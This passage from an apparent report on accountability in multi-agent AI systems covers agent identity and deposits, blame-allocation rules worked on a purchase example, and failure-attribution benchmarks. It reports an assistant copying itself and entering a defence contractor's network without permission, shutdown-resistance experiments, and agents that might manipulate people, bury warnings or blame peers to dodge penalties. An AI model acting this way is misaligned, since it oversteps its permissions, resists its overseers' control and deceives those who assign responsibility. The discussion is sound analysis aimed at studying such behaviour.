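Differences in wealth make it harder to set a fee. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich participants who value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. If cheating gains 1 point, a fee must be at least 100 units to deter the rich. If participants stay for ten rounds on average, a poor one can expect to gain only about 10 points, too little to justify that fee. A fee low enough for the poor would not deter the rich from cheating.

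Deposits treat honest agents better because those agents get their money back. Tying up 400 dollars at 5% interest costs an agent 20 dollars a year. Someone must also decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, which is difficult if a wrong stock figure could be an honest mistake. The deposit has to stay in place until the consequences have had time to appear, which takes at least ten days in the purchase case.

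Gatta and colleagues give a condition for how large a deposit should be. Let v be the value of the business that the agent handles at its best reputation, θ the share it could steal, f its fee as a share of v, r the cost of starting over, and a the cost of tying up each dollar. Stealing brings in more than honest work in the current period as long as the deposit, as a share of v, is below

(θ − f − r/v) / (1 − a)

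For an agent that handles 1,000 dollars, could steal half, earns a 5% fee, pays 20 dollars to start over and loses 2 cents on each dollar deposited, the deposit comes to about 439 dollars, or 44% of the money handled. The calculation leaves out the cost of doing good work, which would raise the figure, and the future income from a good reputation, which would lower it. Larger deposits also make honest work less profitable, which in the model can affect how much effort the agent puts into quality.

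A record can also be tied to hardware. If the manufacturer builds a secret key into each device, a new identity requires a new device. Douceur counts this as relying on an authority too, because everyone must trust the manufacturer to issue the keys properly. The key also identifies the machine rather than the agent, which can move to another machine without changing its behaviour. A rich attacker can still get more identities by buying more devices.

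Tying the record to a verified principal is usually the most durable option. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this the foundational control, since it lets others see that many agents belong to one party. The forty copies of data agent A would then share their supplier's record, whatever their names. This is unfair to a supplier's careful agents, which share the blame for its careless ones. A supplier can also register a new company to escape its record, so verification may need to extend to the company's owners.

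Linking agents to principals can also expose private activities, as the traveller's flight request showed. However, Flanagan notes that a service can confirm that an agent has authority without necessarily knowing who gave it. Friedman and Resnick describe a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier" that combines privacy with a lasting record. An intermediary issues each person only one for a particular market or community.

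The method uses cryptography and works electronically, but they explain it with a paper envelope. The applicant seals a new identifier inside with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. The applicant can now prove that the identifier is valid, although the intermediary has never seen it.

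For agents, the certificate would have to go to the principal, because otherwise every copy of a program could apply for its own. All of a principal's agents in that market could then share one record without revealing who the principal is. Someone still has to verify each applicant. A principal can also lend its identifier to others, although it then risks its own record.

### How many agents the law should count

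Courts and regulators face a similar choice. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies work with other companies' models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist when investigators arrive. It is unclear whether the copies were one agent or seventeen, and whether the other companies' models were part of the same agent.

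Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's actions to a human principal, who may then have to answer for them. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agents themselves. They argue that both are necessary because a principal who took reasonable care may still have been unable to predict or monitor what an agent did.

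They explain their goal-based test for thick identity with identical twins. Suppose Betty breaks the law and a court, unable to tell the twins apart, punishes Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, the punishment has no effect on Betty, and the law should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one agent, because punishing only one does not deter them and they may even help each other confuse the court.

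If we distinguish agents by their goals, seventeen copies working towards a shared goal could be one agent, while two copies with competing goals would be separate agents. This test is hard to apply because nobody can read goals directly from a model's weights, and similar behaviour can come from different goals. Copies can also share weights but have different instructions or memories, and an agent's parts can change one by one until nothing of the original is left.

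Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown experiments that Palisade Research published in July 2025 as a sign that some models care about their copies. Models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence because a change in wording can alter a model's behaviour without revealing a lasting goal. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, owned by people and run by AI systems. The entity's property would give those systems a reason to sort themselves into groups with shared goals.

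Hu and Rong set a stricter requirement, that the identity itself be hard to copy or reset and that abandoning it carry a substantial loss. They think current LLM agents fail this requirement because anyone running one can easily copy, reset or reassemble its parts. They also doubt that a penalty would change the agent even if its identity lasted.

For many purposes, a system that tracks consequences doesn't need to settle how many agents there are. To recover the 900 dollars, the business needs to know who supplied the data agents and the checker. To avoid another loss, it needs to know which other agents use the same model, instructions and tools. The number matters when a rule applies per agent. If the supplier of data agent A must leave a deposit of 400 dollars per agent, it owes 400 dollars if the forty copies count as one agent and 16,000 if they count separately. A ban on "the agent"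 is also unclear, since it might stop one copy and leave thirty-nine running with the same fault.

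## Rules for dividing an outcome among several agents

With a complete log and stable identities, the business in the purchase case knows which agents contributed to its loss, but it still has to decide how to divide the 900 dollars among them. The four rules below give different answers from the same facts.

Each rule compares what happened with what would have happened if some agents had behaved correctly. Here, a data agent behaves correctly if it reports the right figure, and the checker does so if it stops every wrong figure. These are the possible results:

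| Agents that behave wrongly | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|
| None, or only one | 0 |
| Data agents A and B | 0 |
| Data agent A and the checker | 900 |
| Data agent B and the checker | 900 |
| All three (what happened) | 900 |

In the formulas, N is the set of all agents. L(S) is the loss if the agents in set S behave as they actually did and the others behave correctly, so L(N) is 900.

### The but-for test

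Under the but-for test, an agent caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without its action. For agent i, this means

L(N) > 0 and L(N without i) = 0

If data agent A had reported the right figure, B's error would still have led to the order, so A fails the test. B fails it for the same reason. If the checker had worked, there would have been no loss, so the checker is the only cause and owes all 900 dollars.

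Charges based on the test can also add up to less or more than the loss. If the business had no checker, either data agent's error would have been enough to cause the loss, so neither agent would pass the test and nobody would owe anything. If only A and the checker had failed, both would pass, and charging each the full loss would total 1,800 dollars.

Lawyers use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") for cases where either of two faults is enough to produce the outcome. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together produce the outcome and would not do so without it. A's error and the checker's failure form one such set, and B's error and the checker's failure form another, so all three agents are causes. The test does not determine each agent's share of the outcome.

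### The difference reward

The difference reward comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error. If they all receive the same team reward, none of them can tell whether its own action helped. The difference reward compares the team's result with the result if one agent had taken a default action instead:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with cᵢ in place of aᵢ)

Here G is the team's result, a is the list of all the agents' actions, aᵢ is agent i's action, and cᵢ is its default action. In the purchase case, the team's result is −900. The checker's difference reward is −900 − 0 = −900, and each data agent's is −900 − (−900) = 0. These results match the but-for test. The difference reward also works when an action only makes a loss larger. If the checker's failure had increased a loss from 200 to 900 dollars, its difference reward would be −700.

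An early version by Wolpert and Tumer, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes, compares the result with a world in which the agent had never existed. They called it the "wonderful life utility". In other versions the default is an ordinary action, which can be hard to choose. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid the choice by using the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one:

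Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a with a′ in place of aᵢ)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. Q is a learned estimate of the result in situation s, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i chooses a′. The method, COMA, did significantly better than similar methods at controlling units in the video game StarCraft. It has been influential, but newer methods tend to outperform it, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024).

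COMA's average is useful for training but a poor measure of fault, because the formula compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, and an agent that always behaves badly gets no penalty. If the checker passes wrong figures 30% of the time, its average result in this situation is −270, and passing them scores −900 + 270 = −630. If it always passes them, its average is −900, and passing them scores zero.

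### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole loss. Imagine that all the agents start out behaving correctly and then switch, one at a time, to what they really did. Each agent pays for any increase in the loss at the moment it switches. Its share is the average of these payments over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [L(S with i) − L(S)]

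The sum is over every set S of agents that excludes agent i, where n is the total number of agents and |S| is the number in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in S switch before agent i.

Three agents can switch in six orders. In four of them, at least one data agent switches before the checker, so the loss appears when the checker switches. In the other two, the checker switches first, and the loss appears when the next agent switches, A in one order and B in the other. The checker's share is therefore 4/6 of the 900 dollars, or 600 dollars, and each data agent's share is 1/6, or 150 dollars.

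Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the full loss, agents with equal effects get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference gets none. The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents have eight combinations of right and wrong behaviour, while twenty have more than a million, so larger systems need estimates from a random sample of the possible orderings of agents.

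The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law, divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that a version of the Shapley value with unequal weights matches this two-step process.

### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an agent came to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is

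1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this agent. If the agent is not a cause at all, its degree is zero. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter is decisive and has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must change sides before one vote matters, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

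In the purchase case, the checker is already decisive, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. Data agent A becomes decisive with one change, if B reports the right figure, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2.

The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss. The business could divide each by 2 and charge 450, 225 and 225 dollars, but the definition doesn't justify this. The degree is more useful for finding weak points in a system. Chockler and Halpern note that a component with degree 1 is critical, while one with degree 1/3 belongs to a system that can survive any two failures. The checker had degree 1, so the business had no protection against its failure.

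The degree also does not reflect how many ways an agent could have mattered. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a three-player game in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for the outcome, as are players 2 and 3. A related measure, one divided by the size of the smallest responsible group, gives all three players 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. The Shapley value reflects both groups.

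### Choosing a rule

| Rule | Checker | Data agent A | Data agent B | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | $900 | $0 | $0 | Deterrence |
| Difference reward | −900 | 0 | 0 | Learning |
| Shapley value | $600 | $150 | $150 | Compensation |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Finding weak points |

Shares meant to compensate for a loss should add up to that loss, and only the Shapley value guarantees this. For deterrence, each supplier should expect to pay as much as its agent's errors add to the average loss.

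Suppose each data agent is wrong on 10% of orders, the checker fails on 5%, and these failures are independent. If A is wrong, a loss follows 5% of the time. If A is right, a loss follows 0.5% of the time, because B may be wrong and the checker may fail. A's error therefore adds 4.5% of $900, or $40.50, to the average loss.

Under the but-for test, A pays 900 dollars when the checker fails and B is right. This happens in 4.5% of cases, so A's expected payment is 40.50 dollars. Under the Shapley value, A pays 450 dollars in those cases and 150 dollars when all three agents fail, so its expected payment is 21 dollars. A's supplier therefore has a reason to spend up to 40.50 dollars to prevent an error under the but-for test, but only up to 21 dollars under the Shapley value.

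The extra deterrence has a drawback. Under the but-for test, A and the checker pay 1,800 dollars in total whenever they alone cause the loss. If the business kept all of this money, it would profit from its suppliers' mistakes. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) examines related incentives in injury law, where the but-for requirement limits what each injurer can owe.

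The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If both data agents run on the same model, they will often be wrong together, and then neither is decisive. If they always fail together, neither ever pays. It makes more sense to treat them as one party. That party and the checker are then both decisive, and each has a Shapley share of 450 dollars, compared with the 300 dollars the two data agents would owe together if counted separately.

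### Blame for a series of decisions

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that make many decisions in turn. They ask how much better the team could have done on average, and divide that shortfall among the agents. They prove that no method can always satisfy all four of these conditions:

- The agents' blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
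- Agents that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- An agent that makes no difference receives none.
- An agent never receives more blame for a policy that gives the team a better result, if the other agents' policies stay the same.

The Shapley value meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Suppose a business has one data agent, which is always wrong, and a checker that can order a recount. A recount costs 100 dollars and an undetected error costs 110, so the checker should order one. The ideal result, a correct figure and no recount, costs nothing.

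Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate Shapley blame from what each group of agents could save by switching to its best policy while the others carry on as before. (In the purchase case this also gives 600, 150 and 150.)

| | Checker orders a recount | Checker skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the business | $100 | $110 |
| Saving if only the data agent changes | $0 | $110 |
| Saving if only the checker changes | $0 | $10 |
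| Saving if both change | $100 | $110 |
| Data agent's blame | $50 | $105 |
| Checker's blame | $50 | $5 |

The checker receives ten times as much blame for making the better choice. If the business fined it by this rule, its supplier would do better to skip the recount. In an experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, an agent that could override another agent's moves on a grid did not receive the least Shapley blame when it responded best to the other agent's actual behaviour.

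A proposed compromise, called average participation, takes every group of agents and divides what the group could have saved equally among its members, leaving out any agent that never makes a difference. It then averages the results over all the groups. In the purchase case, the checker would receive 300 dollars of blame and each data agent about 171. Roughly 257 dollars would remain unassigned, so the method suits feedback better than compensation.

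### What would have happened otherwise

All of these rules need a model of events that did not happen, and a cause missing from that model cannot be blamed. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a delayed payment. The payment has gone through, but the message confirming it is lost. The agent sees the payment listed as pending, checks again and closes the case, and the customer pays without receiving the goods. A method that can vary only the agent's actions will identify one of them as the cause, rather than the lost message.

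Sharma tested this in a simulated payment system, using fixed programs rather than LLM agents. In 365 cases, lost or delayed messages caused the loss, but the method that considered only agents charged the agents for all of it, about 114,000 dollars in total. The share would differ in a real system, but the method would miss such causes there too. In the purchase case, the model should include the inventory database. If the database sent both data agents an outdated count and they copied it unchanged, the Shapley value would assign 450 dollars each to the database and the checker.

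The order of events also matters. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Both throws count as causes in a model that records only the throws, but only Suzy's does if the model also records which rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if the ordering system had acted on A's figure before B's arrived, B's error would have had no effect, but the business would need timestamps to know this.

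If one agent had acted differently, other agents might have too. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) imagine a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. An influential definition of causation still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because it allows the assassin's choice to stay fixed while the bodyguard's changes.

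The same problem arises in the purchase case if B copies its figure from A. A's error is then decisive, because B would have been right if A had been, but it looks harmless if B's report is held fixed. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) found in its experiments that much of an action's effect often came from other agents' responses to it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for whether each agent would have faced the same information. In a card game between two teams, correcting for the problems they identified changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method. They also found that an agent can reduce its degree under Chockler and Halpern's rule by being ready to make further mistakes. For example, an assassin's degree for poisoning the water falls from 1 to 1/2 if the assassin would have tried again. Their proposed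 methods remove this advantage.

LLM agents add a difficulty because they can respond differently to the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent many times from a chosen step and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. Each rerun also repeats every later decision, so an early step can seem important only because a later one came out differently. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. This gives the probability of a different result, but it can't show what would have happened in the original run, because several causal models can fit the same records and still imply different results for a single case.

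### What counts as correct behaviour

The rules also need a standard to compare each agent with. So far, the checker has been compared with one that stops every wrong figure. Suppose the business instead compares each agent with its absence, as in the wonderful life utility, and orders go out unchecked if there is no checker. Removing the checker would not have prevented the loss, and neither would removing just one data agent, so all three difference rewards are zero. The Shapley shares become 450 dollars for each data agent and nothing for the checker.

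The choice of default determines who pays compensation, but it matters less for learning. The checker's difference reward is 0 for stopping the figures and −900 for passing them if the default is correct behaviour, and 900 and 0 if the default is absence, so stopping them is better by 900 either way. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that a difference reward stays aligned with the team's goal whichever fixed default its designers choose. The default can still affect how quickly agents learn.

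A standard is particularly important for omissions. The stock manager could have counted the shelves, and the supplier could have questioned the order. Either step would have prevented the loss, so both omissions pass the but-for test. Only the checker, however, had the job of catching errors. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses how people's ideas of what is normal affect their judgements about causes, and a definition of causation can take this into account.

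The business should therefore write down each agent's duties before anything goes wrong. If the checker's task was only to find missing or negative numbers, it behaved correctly when it passed two plausible figures. The data agents would then owe 450 dollars each, and the business would learn that nobody was checking the figures against what was on the shelves.

### Luck, and causing harm without being to blame

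*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to outcomes that depend on chance. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

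Braking by the second car alone would have reduced the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.6, and braking by the first car alone would have reduced it to 0.2. The Shapley calculation gives

- First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The total is 0.88, because nobody is responsible for the 0.12 that the cars could not have avoided. The first car has the larger share because braking would have helped it more.

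This principle also reduces the responsibility of unreliable agents. If even a properly working checker would miss half of all wrong figures, the expected Shapley shares in the purchase case would be 300 dollars for each agent, and the checker would owe half as much as before. That is fair if the business knew it was buying a weak checker, but otherwise the supplier would benefit from having sold a bad product.

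An agent that clearly caused a loss may not be to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10.

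The same calculation is possible for data agent A. Suppose it reports an old figure that it has reason to think is wrong. According to the information it has, B is wrong 10% of the time and the checker misses 5% of errors. If the checker misses the error, A has degree 1 when B is right and 1/2 when B is wrong. A's degree of blame is

0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½) = 0.0475

This is far below its actual degree of responsibility of 1/2, because A had good reason to expect the checker to catch the error.

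Blame may depend less on what an agent knew than on what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A doctor who did not know of this danger has degree of blame 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have checked the medical literature, which described the danger, and on that view the degree of blame is high. Likewise, if public records showed that the checker missed half of all errors, A's degree of blame would rise to 0.475. Others therefore have less excuse for relying on an unreliable agent when its record is public.

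Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, although both matter for moral blame. The business may also need to separate blame from payment. If data agent A made an honest mistake it could not have detected, there may be no reason to retrain it or give its work to a competitor, but its supplier could still owe 150 dollars if the contract makes suppliers pay for wrong figures regardless of fault.

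### How far responsibility should extend

A loss can have consequences of its own. Suppose the unneeded stock fills the warehouse, a delivery of medicine has to wait outside and spoils, and a clinic cancels a week of appointments. None of this would have happened without the checker's failure, so the but-for test alone would make the checker responsible for all of it.

Courts limit liability for distant consequences under the doctrine of remoteness, called proximate cause in the United States. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits. Under its rule, a party that breaks a contract is liable for losses that follow naturally from the breach, or that both sides could have expected when they made the contract.

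A similar limit applies to accidents. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and later caught fire, damaging a wharf. The ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire damage, because a reasonable person in their position would not have foreseen that the oil could burn on water. Courts may also decide that someone else's later decision ends the first party's responsibility for the harm that follows, especially if that decision was deliberate and unexpected.

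For software agents, foreseeability could depend on the information they received, as recorded in the log. If the stock manager wrote in its request that the warehouse must have room for medicine, the spoiled delivery was foreseeable. If it did not, the 900 dollars would be a reasonable limit. A more workable standard seems to be what a careful agent in the same job would have checked, rather than what an LLM agent could have predicted. The latter would be risky because an LLM agent can list countless remote possibilities when asked.

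Extending responsibility too far can also make agents behave badly. An agent penalized for everything that follows from its actions has a reason to stop people from doing things that might add to the penalty. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems call this "clinginess". For example, suppose a robot moves a vase from out of a person's reach to a table, and the person then decides to break it. If the penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which the robot did nothing, the robot would be penalized for the broken vase. It could avoid such penalties by keeping people away from vases.

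One remedy is to exempt an agent from the effects of other people's choices. The robot could then let the person break the vase, but it could also escape a penalty by using persuasion or threats to get someone to break it. A general rule that separates such manipulation from ordinary influence is hard to write, because the distinction depends on which kinds of influence people consider acceptable.

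If the checker pays for losses from orders that the stock manager places against its advice, it has a reason to block the manager's orders. If its responsibility always ends when the manager makes a decision, it could hide a warning deep in a long report and let the manager make the mistake. A better rule would end the checker's responsibility only if the manager had received the relevant information in a usable form. The business can check this if the log includes the checker's messages.

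## How accurately automated methods find the responsible agent

The rules for dividing an outcome assume that someone already knows which agents made mistakes. In the purchase case, a person could work this out from six log entries. Real traces can run to hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using LLMs to read them. They call this failure attribution, which means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace of a failed task.

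### The first benchmark

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five specialist agents, and have up to 130 steps.

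A step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that step corrected. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. This is the but-for test applied to single steps, and its result can depend on what happens after the correction. If only data agent A's figure is corrected, the loss still happens, so the first decisive step is the checker's approval. But Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means correcting B and the checker too, which would make A's error the decisive step.

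Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, look for the same answers. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average, compared with about 21% for random guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it identified, it found the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the exact step.

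Its misses were often close, though. On the Magentic-One logs, reading the whole log gave an answer within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. That helps a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it is less useful for a record, because a nearby step may belong to a different agent.

### Scores in 2026

Given simple instructions, newer models do much better than older ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on part of Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs and the right step in 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 57% and 25%. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 long logs, so each log changes a score by 3.6 points.

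A better method can achieve similar step accuracy with the old model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and found the right step in 33% of the long logs and half of the short ones.

Who&When logs record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full traces, including each agent's inputs and a description of the system. An LLM agent that could search these traces named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description, these figures fell to 54% and 17%, which is a strong reason to keep inputs in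 the log.

The LLM agent also had the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, accuracy was 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps. The business in the purchase case would have this information, since it can count its stock once it discovers the loss.

Long traces are still difficult for automated methods. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures from work such as coding, travel planning and using websites. The traces average 156 steps, and half of decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. The best method named the right agent in about half of cases and the right step in about a quarter.

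| Test | Model | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all logs | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% (by another method) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, short logs | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, long logs | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, 28 long logs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Average over three systems | 65.9% | 30.3% | Chen and colleagues |
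| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% | *LongRCA Bench* |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 traces | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% | *LongRCA Bench* |

Length alone does not explain the low scores on LongRCA Bench. All six methods did best on the shortest group of traces, but the best method's accuracy rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest. The groups also contain different kinds of work. Liao and colleagues found that their method's step accuracy held up fairly well on longer logs, although the method named the right agent less often on some of them.

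### What the better methods do differently

An early error can make many later steps look wrong too. In one trace from LongRCA Bench, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the budget but kept the wrong hotel total. A model that looks for suspicious steps might choose the check, or the final plan, rather than the step where the error began.

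The method of Liao and colleagues tries to separate the origin of an error from its effects:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer.
2. It works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, and follows these links backwards.
3. It goes forwards along the same links and marks where an error first appears, spreads or gets corrected.
4. It looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt that does not work.
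5. It selects up to four candidates and asks whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

Step accuracy on the long logs fell from 33% to 2% without the candidates from the tracing in steps 2 and 3. The final question relies on the model's judgement, since nobody reruns the agents. The method also uses fixed rules to decide close cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. A business with a different view of its agents' duties would need to change these rules.

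The best method on *LongRCA Bench* retrieves the instructions that a suspected agent received, if the log contains them. If the agent followed an instruction that already contained the error, the decisive step is the instruction. In the purchase case, this could distinguish a data agent that misread the inventory from one that the stock manager had sent to the wrong warehouse. However, the experiments were too small to show clearly how much checking the instructions helped.

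Rerunning the system is more direct but has improved accuracy only slightly so far. When Chen and colleagues let their LLM agent check its diagnoses by restarting a run from an earlier point, its accuracy in identifying the responsible step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose by less than one percentage point.

Other methods use signals that do not appear in a model's written answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the error that the answers leave out.

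*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) compares how likely a model is to take an action before and after reinforcement learning. An action that became less likely is probably a poor one. On Who&When, this comparison came close to the step accuracy of a method trained specifically for the task, but it requires both versions of the model, and most companies do not publish the earlier one.

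In *POIROT* (2026), the agents audit one another. This is convenient for debugging, but if the results feed into reputation scores, each agent's supplier has a reason to make its agent blame the others.

### Shortcuts in the tests

Human labels are slow to produce, so some benchmarks create failures on purpose. The largest, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the benchmark's single-agent runs out of its tests because methods already do so well on them.

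High scores on such tests can be misleading because inserted errors may leave clues that ordinary errors would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs of an agent that plays text games. In these runs, no written reasoning follows the inserted error. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, but would be useless on an ordinary log.

A method can also score well by favouring early steps if most labelled errors in a benchmark occur early. *StepFinder* (2026), a model trained for this task, is designed to favour early steps, and on the long Who&When logs it found the right step more than three times as often as step-by-step prompting. Zheng and colleagues' classifiers also learned from labelled logs and might have picked up similar patterns. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends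 reporting how much a method improves on a guess based only on position.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether each failure has a single right answer. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed every step of 289 logs. They marked the steps that led to the failure, gave their reasons and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might blame an agent for starting with code instead of searching the web first, while another considers both approaches acceptable.

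MP-Bench keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. When LLMs analysed the same log several times, their answers covered many of the experts' views. According to In and colleagues, earlier low scores came from allowing only one answer, not from the LLMs' lack of ability. This is probably true in part, but allowing several answers also makes it easier to match one by chance.

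In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators who independently labelled the same trace chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. A method that judged as well as one of these annotators would match another on the exact step only about 40% of the time, so an accuracy of 24% is closer to human performance than it looks. The comparison is rough because experts reviewed the disagreements before settling the final labels.

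People seem to agree more easily on whether a step was wrong than on which wrong step caused the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators only marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. Having only three options also makes chance agreement more likely.

Even careful annotators can give different answers if they follow different definitions. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the verifier if it was supposed to catch an earlier error and missed it. LongRCA Bench attributes a failure to the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired. In the purchase case, the first definition points to the checker, while the second probably points to data agent A.

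A single blame label can therefore hide the fact that several answers were reasonable, so a record could instead keep each reviewer's answer. If two of three reviewers blame the checker and one blames data agent A, the record would show two-thirds and one-third. These fractions describe how divided the reviewers are, not how much of the loss each agent owes. All three reviewers might agree to split the loss into 600, 150 and 150 dollars and still disagree about which error was decisive. When reviewers are evenly split, it makes sense to look for more evidence before penalizing anyone.

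### What attribution errors do to a record

Suppose one of five agents causes 60 of 100 failures and the other four cause 10 each. Suppose also that an automated method names the right agent half the time and otherwise names each of the wrong agents equally often.

The method charges the worst agent with 30 of its own failures and 5 of the other agents' failures, a total of 35. It charges each of the other agents with 5 of its own failures, 7.5 of the worst agent's and 3.75 of the remaining three agents', a total of 16.25. The worst agent still ranks first, but the ratio between it and each of the others has shrunk from 6:1 to about 2:1. If penalties were proportional to charges, the worst agent would receive a little over half the penalty it should, and the others would receive 62.5% too much.

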